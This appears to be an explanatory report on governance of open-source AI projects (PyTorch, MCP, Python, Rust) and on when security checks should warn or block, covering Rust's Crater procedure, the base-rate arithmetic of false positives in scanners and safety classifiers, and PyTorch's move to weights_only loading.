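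PyTorch's lead core maintainer appoints and removes core maintainers, and 75% of the core maintainers can remove the lead. With seven core maintainers, as PyTorch had in December 2025, that means six of them. The project recently changed leads without a dispute. Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, wanted to step down, and PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change* reports that the core maintainers met on 2 May 2026 and chose Alban Desmaison. The maintainer list that PyTorch (2019) has kept for seven years still labelled the position "BDFL" in April 2026, but PyTorch (2026) had dropped the label by June.

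A separate body, the PyTorch Foundation, handles the money. Meta, Facebook's parent company, where PyTorch began, handed the project to the new foundation in 2022. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects. Companies that join at the highest level each appoint a member of the PyTorch Foundation's governing board. PyTorch's governance page describes technical and business governance as "strictly separated", so that no company can buy influence over technical decisions.

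The PyTorch Foundation's charter, as amended in February 2025, only partly separates the board from technical decisions. It bars the board from technical management, including setting the rules for choosing maintainers, but lets four-fifths of the board remove or replace the lead maintainer, who appoints the core maintainers and settles their disputes. The board therefore could not directly reverse a new safety default it disliked, but it could dismiss the lead maintainer, who has the final say.

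Competing companies would rarely reach the four-fifths threshold over one default. The charter does not explain how this power fits with the core maintainers' right to choose their own lead. The announcement of Desmaison's appointment mentions only the core maintainers' vote.

### The Model Context Protocol

The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. MCP specifies how a program that runs a model connects to outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. Like an IETF standard, it can require the program to ask for the user's consent before using a tool, but its maintainers cannot force developers to comply.

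In July 2025 the Model Context Protocol project introduced formal governance. Its Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) were inspired by Python's PEPs and Rust's RFCs, according to the announcement. Anyone can write an SEP, but it needs a sponsor before formal review and closes if it doesn't find one within six months. After review, the Core Maintainers accept or reject it, and an accepted proposal becomes final once someone has built a working example.

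MCP borrowed the form of these documents without the checks on the people who rule on them. Under the Model Context Protocol's current rules, there are three ranks:

- Maintainers look after one area each, such as the documentation or the software kit for a particular programming language.
- Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. They appoint and remove Maintainers, and can veto Maintainers' decisions by majority vote.
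- Lead Maintainers, whom the rules also call BDFLs, appoint and remove Core Maintainers and can veto any decision.

Under the Model Context Protocol's description of these roles, the Core Maintainers approve breaking changes, which would include most new blocks, and a Lead Maintainer can act alone. The description calls the lead position a founding role "held for life", but in practice people can join and leave it. Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented the protocol with David Soria Parra, now has emeritus status, and in April 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Den Delimarsky was joining Soria Parra as a second Lead Maintainer.

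The Model Context Protocol adopted succession rules for its Lead Maintainers after a December 2025 proposal. When a lead leaves, any remaining leads choose the successor. The Core Maintainers may declare a lead unable to continue. Unlike PyTorch's core maintainers, they cannot remove a lead because they disagree with a decision. A Lead Maintainer who vetoed a popular safety requirement would have to explain the veto publicly, but could not lose the position over it.

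The same proposal created a procedure for amending the rules, which the project had lacked. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment. It must include exact wording and a written reason, and the comment period must last at least five days. Two-thirds of all the Core Maintainers must then approve it in a recorded vote.

LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company through which MCP legally exists, must also approve any amendment, so the Linux Foundation can veto changes to how MCP is governed. It has no vote under the rules on proposals for the protocol itself, and therefore no formal say in whether MCP should require a new block.

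| Project | Who decides on a new default or requirement | Who appoints them | Who can overrule or remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Steering Council or its delegate | Core team, by election | Core team can remove council members by a two-thirds vote |
| IETF | Steering group, after chairs judge consensus | A committee drawn by lot chooses most of the steering group, which appoints chairs | A recall committee can remove directors; implementers can ignore the standard |
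| Rust | The team responsible for the subject | Mostly the team itself | Leadership Council can move the team's work elsewhere in extreme cases |
| PyTorch | Module and core maintainers | Core maintainers appoint module maintainers; the lead appoints core maintainers | Core maintainers can veto module decisions; the lead settles disputes among core maintainers |
| MCP | Core Maintainers | Lead Maintainers | Any Lead Maintainer |

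### Who employs the decision-makers

Companies often present moving a project to a foundation as giving up control. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), Meta promised that "a diverse group of board members" from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia would make decisions.

Meta gave up control of the board gradually. For the first year, the charter gave it 1.2 times as many votes as all the other members together, or about 55% of the total. The charter sets no special figure for the second year, and in the third year Meta's share was about 44%. Since 14 September 2025, Meta has had one vote, like every other member. The Linux Foundation or its subsidiary holds PyTorch's trademarks, so Meta could not take the name back.

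But the board does not set torch.load's defaults. When PyTorch announced that Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki were joining the core maintainers, it listed five of the seven as working for Meta, one for Nvidia and one for Fireworks.ai, which runs AI models for customers. Fields reported in *PyTorch co-creator steps down from foundation, leaves Meta* that Chintala then left Meta. PyTorch (2025) named the same seven maintainers in December, so Meta still employed four of them unless someone else had changed jobs. The following April, the PyTorch Conference (2026) programme still listed one of the four, Edward Yang, as a research engineer at Meta.

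PyTorch responds that maintainers serve as individuals and keep their positions when they change jobs. Chintala's case supports this, because he was still listed as lead months after leaving Meta, and Meta had no right to replace him with another employee. Meta also pays many engineers to work on PyTorch, so promoting the most experienced contributors means promoting many Meta staff, even if nobody favours them.

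Still, an employer decides what its engineers do during working hours, and it may also control the systems they use. PyTorch's governance page for version 2.1, released a year after the foundation began, still said that outsiders could not become committers, because adding a change to the official code involved a step that only Facebook employees could trigger. The page included a promise to look for alternatives, and the process may have changed since, but moving PyTorch to a foundation had not by itself removed that obstacle.

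MCP's decision-makers come from more companies. The Agentic AI Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, now houses the protocol. Its *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) describes an onstage discussion among maintainers from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026) called the promotion of Amazon's Clare Liguori to Core Maintainer "a meaningful neutrality signal".

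The newsletter is right about the Core Maintainers, where Liguori has a vote that Anthropic does not control. That vote matters less because only the two leads, Soria Parra and Delimarsky, can veto the group's decisions. Soria Parra works for Anthropic, and so does Delimarsky, according to the same newsletter. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* notes that Peter Alexander, a Core Maintainer, also works there. At least three of the eight people in the core group, which includes the leads, are therefore Anthropic employees.

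None of this proves that Meta or Anthropic tells its employees how to vote, but Python lets no more than two of its five council members share an employer because even the appearance of control can damage trust. If three of the top five candidates work for the same company, the lowest-ranked of them loses the seat to the candidate in sixth place. A council member's job change can also force a resignation if it breaks this limit.

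Rust limits its seven-member council to two representatives from any one company. If those affected cannot agree on who should leave, the project removes one of them at random. The limit does not cover Rust's teams, which make most of the technical decisions.

Such limits can exclude people who know a project well, and a small AI project that depends on one company's engineers might struggle to fill its seats. The Model Context Protocol has a narrower safeguard. When a working group leader escalates a dispute, its rules call for a Core Maintainer who does not share an employer with the people involved. No similar rule covers a Lead Maintainer's veto, and only Soria Parra or Delimarsky could propose the amendment needed to add one.

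## Evidence required before a check may block

A maintainer with the authority to turn on blocking still needs a way to tell whether the check is good enough. Rust's compiler developers have a written procedure that helps them estimate how much existing code a new compiler error would break. The procedure is much less useful for estimating how much harm the error would prevent. Maintainers of a malware scanner or a content filter need both estimates.

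### Rust's procedure for breaking bug fixes

The Rust compiler sometimes accepts code that it should reject, perhaps because of a hole in the rules that keep programs from misusing memory. When developers close the hole, some existing programs stop compiling. In 2016 nikomatsakis (2016), in *Best practices for bug fixes in the compiler*, proposed a procedure for such changes, and the project adopted it that August. The text, Rust's *RFC 1589*, aims for "a gradual period of warnings" with clear guidance on how to fix the code. The compiler developers' current handbook, rustc-dev-guide's *Procedures for breaking changes*, keeps the same steps:

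1. The developer tests the change with Crater, a bot that compiles every package on crates.io, Rust's public registry, and many public GitHub repositories. After a few days Crater lists the packages that used to compile and no longer do.
2. The developer opens a tracking issue, a public page that explains the change and how to fix affected code.
3. The compiler starts to warn about the code but still accepts it.
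4. The developers wait for at least one release cycle, which lasts six weeks.
5. They hold a final comment period, which lasts another cycle, and then choose one of three outcomes. They can convert the warning into an error, revert the change and go on accepting the code, or defer the decision while they wait or try something else.

The tracking issue also collects evidence that Crater cannot provide. Its template, Rust's *Future Incompatibility Tracking Issue*, tells readers they can "register a complaint if you feel the change should not be made". Reverting is easy at this stage because no program has stopped compiling yet.

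Developers can skip the warning if the change will have a negligible effect. As a rule of thumb, rustc-dev-guide allows them to go straight to an error if they find fewer than 10 affected projects on crates.io. They count every project that fails, not every separate cause, so one faulty library exceeds the limit if a dozen other packages fail with it. They must still open the tracking issue and point to it in the error message, and they should send fixes to the affected projects. A limit this low makes sense if one developer is supposed to help every author.

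Above the limit, the compiler has to warn first unless the compiler team grants an exemption. If a warning isn't technically feasible, the developers should limit the error to as few cases as possible and help authors publish corrected versions before the change takes effect. Rust's language team considered a similar compromise when Crater found 628 failures from one proposed change. One member called that "not that small", while another pointed out that almost all the failures were on GitHub. According to the minutes, the second member then proposed refusing everything except the pattern behind those failures, which would get a block that programmers could override. The team would decide later whether to go further.

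### One lint from proposal to error

A calling convention is a set of rules for how one piece of compiled code passes data to another. Many conventions exist only on certain processors. The Rust compiler already rejected unsupported conventions in most places, but not in function pointers, which are variables that refer to functions.

In August 2024 tdittr (2024) proposed extending the check to function pointers. The change produced new errors and might break existing code, so tdittr asked whether it needed a Crater run. By mid-September the project had opened Rust's *Tracking issue for future-incompatibility lint unsupported_fn_ptr_calling_conventions* (2024), and the check arrived in October as a warning. Programmers saw a message, reproduced in Rust's *UNSUPPORTED_FN_PTR_CALLING_CONVENTIONS*, that the compiler had previously accepted their code and that "it will become a hard error in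 a future release!"

From version 1.87, in May 2025, programmers also received the warning when the problem was in a library they depended on. The following month, workingjubilee (2025) proposed turning the warning into an error. Otherwise, the compiler could try to compile a function call using rules that did not exist for that processor and might produce a faulty program without anyone noticing.

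Crater tested 643,383 packages and repositories and listed 57, or about one in 11,000, as no longer compiling and 16 as newly compiling. Some of the 57 were false alarms, because the test machine had apparently run out of disk space while building well-known libraries such as libc. Most of the real failures seemed to come from one programming pattern, and workingjubilee offered to send fixes to two libraries, retour and size-of. People at size-of had apparently noticed the warning already, and the maintainer was happy to publish a corrected version.

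Ralf Jung, one of the reviewers, asked about a few unusual cases that the compiler would now reject without ever having warned about them. workingjubilee thought a warning period would achieve little for those cases, because nobody could use such code without running into an existing warning or error. Jung and a second reviewer approved the change, and it was merged on 24 June 2025, in time for Rust 1.90, after programmers had had about eight months of warnings.

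### What a Crater run leaves out

Crater can compile only code that it can download. Companies keep a lot of code private, and a pattern that is rare in public packages may be common inside one firm. The waiting period partly makes up for this gap, because the firm's programmers will see the warning if they update their compiler regularly. But a later Rust RFC pointed out that Cargo hid warnings about downloaded libraries, so a whole warning period could pass without anyone learning that a neglected library was about to break.

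Programmers also turn warnings off. The January 2026 minutes from Rust (2026) discuss Diesel, a library that had stopped building with a test version of the compiler. Diesel's developers had suppressed the relevant warning.

Results also go out of date. When Rust's language team reconsidered a restriction it had already approved, the minutes recorded that more packages had come to rely on the forbidden pattern since the last Crater run. And a run that only builds each package, like the one for calling conventions, won't reveal programs that still compile but now behave differently.

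Rust's never type shows how much a count of failures depends on the exact change developers test. Programmers use this type for a computation that never produces a value, such as one that ends the program. To make it available everywhere, the developers had to change what the compiler assumes when some older code leaves a type unstated. In September 2025 they tested the milder step of making two existing warnings about such code block by default. Rust (2025) recorded 474 failures among 693,868 packages and repositories. The developers took that step in December, and Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.92.0* (2025) called about 500 affected packages acceptable, partly because programmers could still override the block.

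The following April, *stabilize never type* (WaffleLapkin, 2026) tested the full change, and 3,277 packages failed, nearly seven times the September count. Crater marked 1,149 results as spurious and tested only 9,024 packages this time, so the failures do not mean that a third of all Rust code would break. The count probably rose because the milder block applied only to people building the affected package itself, while the full change would also stop anyone who depended on an old version of it. Programmers also could not override the full change.

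The Rust language team's *Triage meeting 2026-04-22* (2026) records the team's argument over that number. WaffleLapkin said waiting would not help, since the libraries' authors had fixed the problem and users had seen warnings for a long time. Jack Huey replied that some 3,000 packages was "a lot of breakage" and that patches to about a dozen old library versions might at least halve the breakage. The team put off the decision to get more data and to contact the biggest libraries' authors. The change was merged into the official code on 25 August, according to ettolrach (2026) in *Rust*, and reached users in November. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026) mentions fixes to public packages that the change had broken. The delay was useful because it gave the developers time to reduce the damage as well as measure it.

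Crater's biggest omission is that it counts the programs a change would break but not the faults it would prevent. Rust's developers judge that benefit themselves. When another proposal turned out to break more than 3,000 packages, a language team member wanted to revisit it "considering how not strongly motivated this was", according to Rust's minutes. The reason for the calling-convention change was strong and the damage was small, so nobody needed to estimate how many faulty programs the old behaviour had produced.

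### When most alarms are false

Maintainers of an AI framework could copy the first step of Rust's procedure and run a new check on public models before it blocks anything. Qin and colleagues' study of pickle files on Hugging Face is close to such a test. Under Rust's rule of thumb, the 21 harmless files labelled "unsafe" in their sample would probably be enough to require a warning period.

However, the warning would help less than it does in Rust. A Rust programmer who gets a warning has written the forbidden pattern and can replace it. A publisher whose model is wrongly flagged has nothing to fix, while a warning gives the publisher of a malicious model time to disguise it. So before the check blocks anything, its maintainers need to know what share of its alarms are correct.

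Suppose a scanner checks 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 990 malicious files, misses 10, and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless files. Only about 9% of the 10,980 flagged files are malicious.

A scanner described as 99% accurate therefore flags about ten harmless files for every malicious one, because harmless files are so much more common. In general, if *p* is the malicious share of all files, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the malicious share of flagged files is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table shows how the results for the million files change with the rates.

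| Malicious files | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Malicious share of flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 500 | 9,990 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
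| 0.001% | 99% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Cutting false positives tenfold raises the share of flagged items that are malicious from 9% to 50%, while perfect detection hardly raises it. Developers who want a scanner to block should therefore usually reduce its false positives first.

The same scanner is already useful for monitoring. One file in a thousand is malicious, compared with one in eleven of the files it flags. An analyst can clear the other ten without their publishers ever knowing about the alarm. If the scanner blocks files, it refuses the harmless ones before anyone reviews them.

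Real figures can be better or worse than those in the example. In Qin and colleagues' sample, the "unsafe" label had a false-positive rate of about 0.24%, assuming nearly all the files were harmless. At that rate, a scanner would wrongly flag about 2,400 of the example's 999,000 harmless files. But malicious files may be far rarer than the example's one in a thousand. At a 1% false-positive rate, a scanner would flag nearly 33,000 harmless repositories among those Düzgün scanned, or more than 6,000 for each malicious model found there.

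### What each mistake costs

A block can be worthwhile even if most of the files it stops are harmless, depending on how much more harm a malicious file does than a wrongful refusal. In the example, the check wrongly refuses 9,990 files and correctly refuses 990, so blocking does more good than allowing everything if a malicious file does at least 10.1 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal wastes ten minutes, a malicious file has to do harm equivalent to more than about an hour and 40 minutes of lost time. Someone whose passwords are stolen will probably lose more than that. If only 0.001% of files are malicious, the threshold rises to about 170 hours.

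Ten minutes is a fair guess for a user who can download the same model in another format, but it may be far too low in other cases. A publisher could lose customers if its model stops loading for everyone, and a company could lose a day's work if the refusal halts an automated job overnight. An override reduces the harm from most wrongful refusals, but some people will also use it to load malicious files.

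Maintainers should compare blocking with warning as well as with doing nothing. Suppose 80% of people with a malicious file stop when warned, but only 20% of people with a harmless one do, because users can often tell a familiar model from a strange one. The warning alone then stops 792 malicious files. A block would stop another 198, but it would also refuse 7,992 harmless files that users would have opened despite the warning. That is about 40 extra wrongful refusals for each extra malicious file stopped, four times as many as in the comparison with doing nothing. If users ignore every warning, the ratio returns to about ten. Maintainers should therefore find out how people respond to a warning before turning it into a block.

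False positives also accumulate when a check runs many times in one task. If an agent takes 100 harmless steps and a check wrongly blocks 1% of such steps, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is still nearly 10%. Someone monitoring the agent can ignore one mistaken alert in a hundred, but a block at any step may leave the whole task unfinished.

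### Reading the test results of a text classifier

Developers use safety classifiers to label a language model's input or output as harmful or harmless. A classifier's published score can look excellent because its test set contains a much higher share of harmful text than ordinary use does. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, a classifier with the same error rates as the scanner above flags 990 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are true. If only 0.1% of prompts in ordinary use are harmful, just 9% of the same classifier's alarms are true.

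The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts detected, can fall from 0.99 to about 0.17 as harmful prompts become rarer. Maintainers therefore need separate figures for the false-positive rate and the detection rate, and an estimate of how common harmful prompts are among their own users.

Developers also need to test the classifier on enough harmless prompts. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 of them, a standard statistical rule says, with 95% confidence, that its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse around 3,000 of every million harmless prompts. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, developers would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a single error.

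The choice of test examples matters as much as their number. A classifier will rarely flag requests for recipes, but it may often flag a nurse who asks about fatal doses or a novelist who describes a murder. A test set full of recipes would make blocking look safer than it is, and one with only difficult cases would make it look riskier.

Detection rates have a similar weakness. Developers can test only against attacks they know about or can invent, while attackers can study an openly released classifier and look for wording it misses. A detection rate of 99% measured on last year's attacks may not hold for next year's. Wrongful refusals will continue at much the same rate even if the classifier stops catching attackers, because ordinary users don't change their wording to evade it.

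### Rare but grave harms

A low share of true alarms does not rule out blocking, because in the break-even calculation a sufficiently large harm outweighs any fixed number of small ones. Some people will argue that certain harms are so grave that almost any number of false positives is acceptable. For example, annoying a million users may seem justified if a filter prevents even one person from getting workable help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

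But on its own, this argument would also justify refusing every request, so maintainers have to judge each increase in strictness by what it adds. If they make the scanner more sensitive, so that it detects 99.5% of malicious files but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it catches five more malicious files and refuses 39,960 more harmless files, or about 8,000 for each extra detection. Only the harm prevented by those five detections can justify the extra refusals, because the scanner already caught the other 990 malicious files at the less sensitive setting.

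Users of open-source software can also respond to wrongful refusals by switching the check off. If half the users did so, and they received half of the malicious files and half of the harmless ones, the original scanner would stop 495 malicious files instead of 990. A scanner that detected only 80% of malicious files, but wrongly refused so few files that everyone kept it on, would stop 800. This is a reason to want fewer false positives when the harm is grave.

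The argument that a grave harm justifies a block is weakest when the dangerous person is the user. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a strong reason to remove an open-source filter or find a copy without one, while legitimate users such as nurses and novelists will mostly keep the official version and its mistakes. Detecting 99% of harmful requests in a test therefore does not mean preventing 99% of the harm. Maintainers who justify a block by the gravity of the harm should count only the cases in which the block would stop someone, which may be far fewer than the number of alarms.

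## Changing a default from warning to refusal

PyTorch's developers offered a safer way to load model files in 2022. In 2024 they began warning users who had not chosen a setting, and in January 2025 they made the safer way the default. The new default blocked many harmless files, and some downstream developers responded by switching the protection off. Python's developers have made similar changes to archive extraction, HTTPS connections and package installation, with very different amounts of notice. In one case they had to add a better way to opt out after the refusal had taken effect.

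### How opening a file can run code

Pickle saves a Python object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python runs those instructions in order. Most only produce data, such as a number, text or a list. But rebuilding some objects requires code, so a pickle file can also make the interpreter call any function that Python can import. A legitimate file might call the function that builds a tensor, the grid of numbers in which PyTorch stores a model's weights. A malicious file can call a function that runs a system command, and the command runs during loading, before the program has a model to inspect.

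When weights_only is on, torch.load uses a different interpreter, which imports nothing while it reads the file. If the file names a function or class that is not on a list of approved names (an allowlist), the loader stops with an error. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the list covers some basic types and whatever a plain "state dict" requires, which is a table that gives each of a model's tensors a name. PyTorch's developers recommend saving models as state dicts.

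PickleScan looks for functions known to be dangerous, while the restricted loader refuses everything that PyTorch's developers have not approved. A refusal is therefore no evidence that a file is malicious. The developers could also predict which harmless files would fail, and *BC-Breaking Change* listed them in advance. They included models saved whole instead of as state dicts, and files containing custom tensor types or arrays from NumPy, a widely used numerical library.

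### From an option to a default

The PyTorch change *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* left the new option off by default. Edward Yang, a core maintainer, approved the change as a partial answer to a security issue on GitHub. The change also added TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD, an environment variable, which is a setting that a program reads from the system it runs on. Administrators could use it to turn on restricted loading for every program without editing any of them.

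Version 2.4, released in July 2024, began to warn programmers who had not set weights_only. Setting it to either True or False silenced the warning. With True, programmers could find out early which of their files would fail. Setting it to False kept the old behaviour and exempted their program from the coming refusal.

On 4 November 2024, Mikayla Gawarecki, a PyTorch developer, announced that the new default was in the nightlies, PyTorch's daily test builds. Gawarecki called ordinary pickle loading "inherently unsafe" and pointed to a recent incident at ByteDance, in which an intern had reportedly attacked large training runs, partly by hiding malicious code in checkpoints (saved copies of a model). The default reached everyone else in version 2.6 on 29 January 2025, and PyTorch (2025) described it as a security improvement that would break some existing programs. By then, users had seen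 warnings for about six months, and developers who tested against the nightlies had had nearly three months to try the refusal.

The decision needed no vote by the core maintainers or the foundation. PyTorch's *Security Policy* explains that a bot merges a change once the people listed for that part of the code have reviewed it. PyTorch's governance rules do call for a public discussion on GitHub before a breaking change, but Gawarecki posted on the forum after the merge and asked people who had problems to file an issue. Months later the post had 8,869 views and no replies. The lack of replies is weak evidence of agreement, because users of downstream programs had little reason to read a forum for PyTorch's own developers.

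### The error message and its two remedies

When PyTorch refuses to load a file, the error message gives two ways to load it anyway if the user trusts the source. The first and easier way is to set weights_only to False. This "will likely succeed", but it also lets the file run any code. The second is to keep the restriction and approve the function or class that caused the error.

The available overrides differ a good deal in scope:

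- With safe_globals, a programmer approves named functions or classes for one section of a program.
- With add_safe_globals, the approval lasts until the program ends or the programmer clears it.
- Setting weights_only to False affects a single call to torch.load, but removes the restriction from it completely.
- Setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD restores the old default for a whole program, except in calls where the programmer has chosen a value.

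The narrow remedies take more work. PyTorch has a tool that lists the unapproved names in a file, but it examines the file without loading it, so it misses types that are created only during loading. Someone with NumPy data can approve every name on the list and then get another error. A user in a hurry will probably set `weights_only=False` before getting that far.

The variable that relaxes restricted loading was new in version 2.6. PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables* page for 2.5 lists only the variable that forces restricted loading, while the 2.6 page lists both. The forcing variable is stronger because it overrides a programmer's explicit False, while the relaxing variable does not override an explicit True.

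### What downstream developers did

Some of them adapted their code. ONNX Runtime runs models made with PyTorch and other frameworks. Its *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* describes changing two scripts in 2026 to request restricted loading explicitly. The new default protects only people with PyTorch 2.6 or later, so a project that supports older versions still has to request restricted loading.

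One function in Transformers wrapped a call to torch.load in a safety measure that did nothing on PyTorch versions before 2.6, although the code looked equally safe on every version. Transformers' *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* corrected this by adding weights_only=True to the call itself.

The refusal reached users of Lightning AI's library for training PyTorch models later, because the library began to follow PyTorch's default only in its own version 2.6.0. In November 2025, ten months after the PyTorch release, a developer of Anemoi, a European research centre's weather-forecasting software, wrote that the project now had to specify False when loading its checkpoints. The risk is fairly small for a team that opens only checkpoints it has trained itself, but it is not zero, since the ByteDance incident involved checkpoints inside one company.

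Other developers restored, or proposed restoring, the old behaviour for everyone who runs their code. In a copy of the speech program Coqui TTS, Coqui's *Fix* added weights_only=False to two calls that load files, "for PyTorch 2.6+ compatibility". vviitani-amd proposed the same for fairseq, a library for translation and other language tasks, to keep it working as before. In *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, ahmetozer27 proposed a similar change to the Bark speech generator, quoting PyTorch's error message and adopting the first remedy it lists.

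Each of these edits adds the same short argument wherever a program loads a file, which takes the decision away from the person who bears the risk. Someone who opens a malicious voice file in the edited copy of Coqui TTS gets neither PyTorch's old warning nor its new refusal, and has no reason to suspect that a developer turned the check off.

PyTorch Geometric, a library for data arranged as networks, automatically fell back to unrestricted loading when restricted loading failed, so it could load the same files that restricted loading should refuse. Its developers have since deprecated the fallback and now want programmers to choose between restricted and unrestricted loading themselves.

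### A block creates a promise

PyTorch once only advised users to avoid files from strangers, so anyone attacked through a pickle file had been warned. Now that PyTorch provides a restricted loader, users can reasonably expect it to work. The security policy for version 2.6 describes loading with weights_only=True as "secure to our knowledge", but adds that safetensors has a much smaller attack surface. It also says never to load an untrusted file with the setting off.

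In April 2025 the public learned that this confidence had been misplaced for older versions. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with weights_only=True. The person who found the flaw pointed out, in the advisory that OSV reproduces, that PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe and that people turn it on for that reason.

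PyTorch's developers had already fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, so people who had upgraded were not affected. Those still exposed included careful users who had turned on restricted loading in an older version. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, someone who could not upgrade from 2.1.2 had tried to copy ten changes from 2.6 and got a series of errors. The person who replied discouraged the attempt and said the flaw "only matters if you load untrusted model from the wild", which people shouldn't do anyway. That advice is sensible, but a restricted loader is much less useful if people can rely on it only for files they already trust.

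Another flaw remained after restricted loading became the default. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.8 and credits Ji'an Zhou with finding it. A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and might then run code. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24747* lists version 2.10.0 as the first with a fix. By then, the default had been in force for about a year.

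The new default also did not change other loading functions. In March 2026, ez-lbz reported in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* that torch.export.load, which opens a different kind of PyTorch file, could still fall back to unrestricted pickle loading.

PyTorch's documentation now describes the protection more cautiously, as something that "narrows the surface" for attacks that run code. Restricted loading does not stop a file designed to exhaust the computer's resources, and memory corruption may still be possible, even in code that uses the data after loading.

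The old default is still not preferable, because it let an attacker run code without exploiting a flaw. But the block gave PyTorch's maintainers more work, because they now have to treat a way around the loader as a vulnerability, publish it and fix it. Dower avoided most of this work for Python's audit hooks by ruling that bypassing a hook added after startup was not a security flaw. PyTorch's maintainers could hardly do the same, since they had told people to use weights_only for protection. Some users may also open files they would once have avoided, so each new flaw would expose more people.

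### Asking before running downloaded code

An allowlist cannot help when running someone else's code is the purpose of the feature. PyTorch's torch.hub downloads a repository from GitHub and uses its code to build a model. Up to version 2.10, it warned about an untrusted repository but ran the code anyway. According to the notes for version 2.11, torch.hub now asks for explicit confirmation if the repository is not on a trusted list. The developers removed the setting that only warned, but a programmer can skip the question by setting trust_repo to True.

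Asking the user works well when someone is at the keyboard. Nobody can answer during an automated overnight job, so its author has to set trust_repo=True beforehand, and the setting stays in the script for every later run.

The Transformers library has a comparable setting, trust_remote_code. Some models on Hugging Face need Python code that the publisher supplies with the weights. The setting is off by default, so Transformers does not run that code unless the user agrees. Agreeing grants much more access than approving one class for torch.load, because the publisher's code can then do anything the user's own programs can do. The publisher can also change the code later, so a user who has read it should specify the exact revision to download. Publishers can also include trust_remote_code=True in the example code on the model's page, and many users who copy it will consent without considering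 whether to trust the code.

### Archive extraction: two years of warnings

A tar archive combines many files into one, and a malicious archive can place files outside the folder the user chose. Python's documentation had long told programmers to inspect untrusted archives before extracting them, but many skipped this step or did it incorrectly. In *PEP 706*, Viktorin (2023) argued that these warnings were not enough and that dangerous operations "should look dangerous" in a program's code. The Python Steering Council accepted the proposal after a public discussion.

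Viktorin defined three filters. The "fully_trusted" filter keeps the old behaviour, while "tar" refuses to put files outside the chosen folder and removes some risky permissions. The strictest, "data", also refuses links that lead outside the folder, as well as special files that represent devices. Python 3.12 and 3.13 warned programmers who had not chosen a filter, and Python 3.14 applied "data" by default in October 2025. Two releases is the shortest notice Python's policy allows, but with one release a year it still gave programmers two years, about four times as long as PyTorch gave.

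For the first six months of the notice period, the warning pointed to a line inside Python's own tar code instead of the line in the project that needed changing. Python normally hides this kind of warning unless it comes from a program's main file, so the mistake probably kept many people from seeing it at all. A programmer complained to the developers of CPython, the standard version of Python, and CPython (2024) corrected the mistake in April 2024.

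Another user considered the warning itself a breaking change and asked for its removal. The function shutil.unpack_archive opens both tar and zip files, but the argument that silences the warning for a tar file causes an error for a zip file. Viktorin had written in the discussion thread *PEP 706* about being "not too happy" with that interaction.

Viktorin promised less in the proposal than PyTorch did in its security policy. He rejected an earlier idea for a separate SafeTarFile class because no general tool could make archives safe from all unwanted behaviour, and because people who kept using the old class would stay unprotected. Python's documentation now warns that none of the filters blocks every dangerous feature.

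Programmers can choose a filter for one extraction or for a whole program. To set one for a whole program, they must supply the filter function itself, not its name, because an older version of Python would silently ignore the name and extract everything. Viktorin anticipated the kind of mistake that Transformers' developers later had to correct. Companies that distribute Python could change the default sooner, and Viktorin's employer made "data" the default in its own versions while the official ones still only gave warnings, according to Red Hat's *python3.12 defaults to fully trusted tarfile data filter*.

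### HTTPS: the refusal came before the migration tools

An address that begins with "https" should lead to an encrypted connection with the right server. Until late 2014, Python's standard web functions encrypted the connection but did not check the server's certificate, so an attacker on the network could impersonate any site. *PEP 476* (Gaynor, 2014) proposed checking certificates by default. Gaynor regarded the missing check as a bug, because connections to the wrong server were already silently failing to do what users had asked. Python began refusing connections that failed the check without first introducing a warning stage. The change came in maintenance releases such as Python 2.7.9, which people usually install for fixes rather than new behaviour.

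Van Rossum, who still had the final say on Python, wanted an easy override. An email from Peterson (2014), in *PEP 476*, quotes Van Rossum as saying that he had assumed programmers could turn off the check with one parameter, and that learning otherwise changed his position on Python 2.7. The developers then added such a parameter for individual connections.

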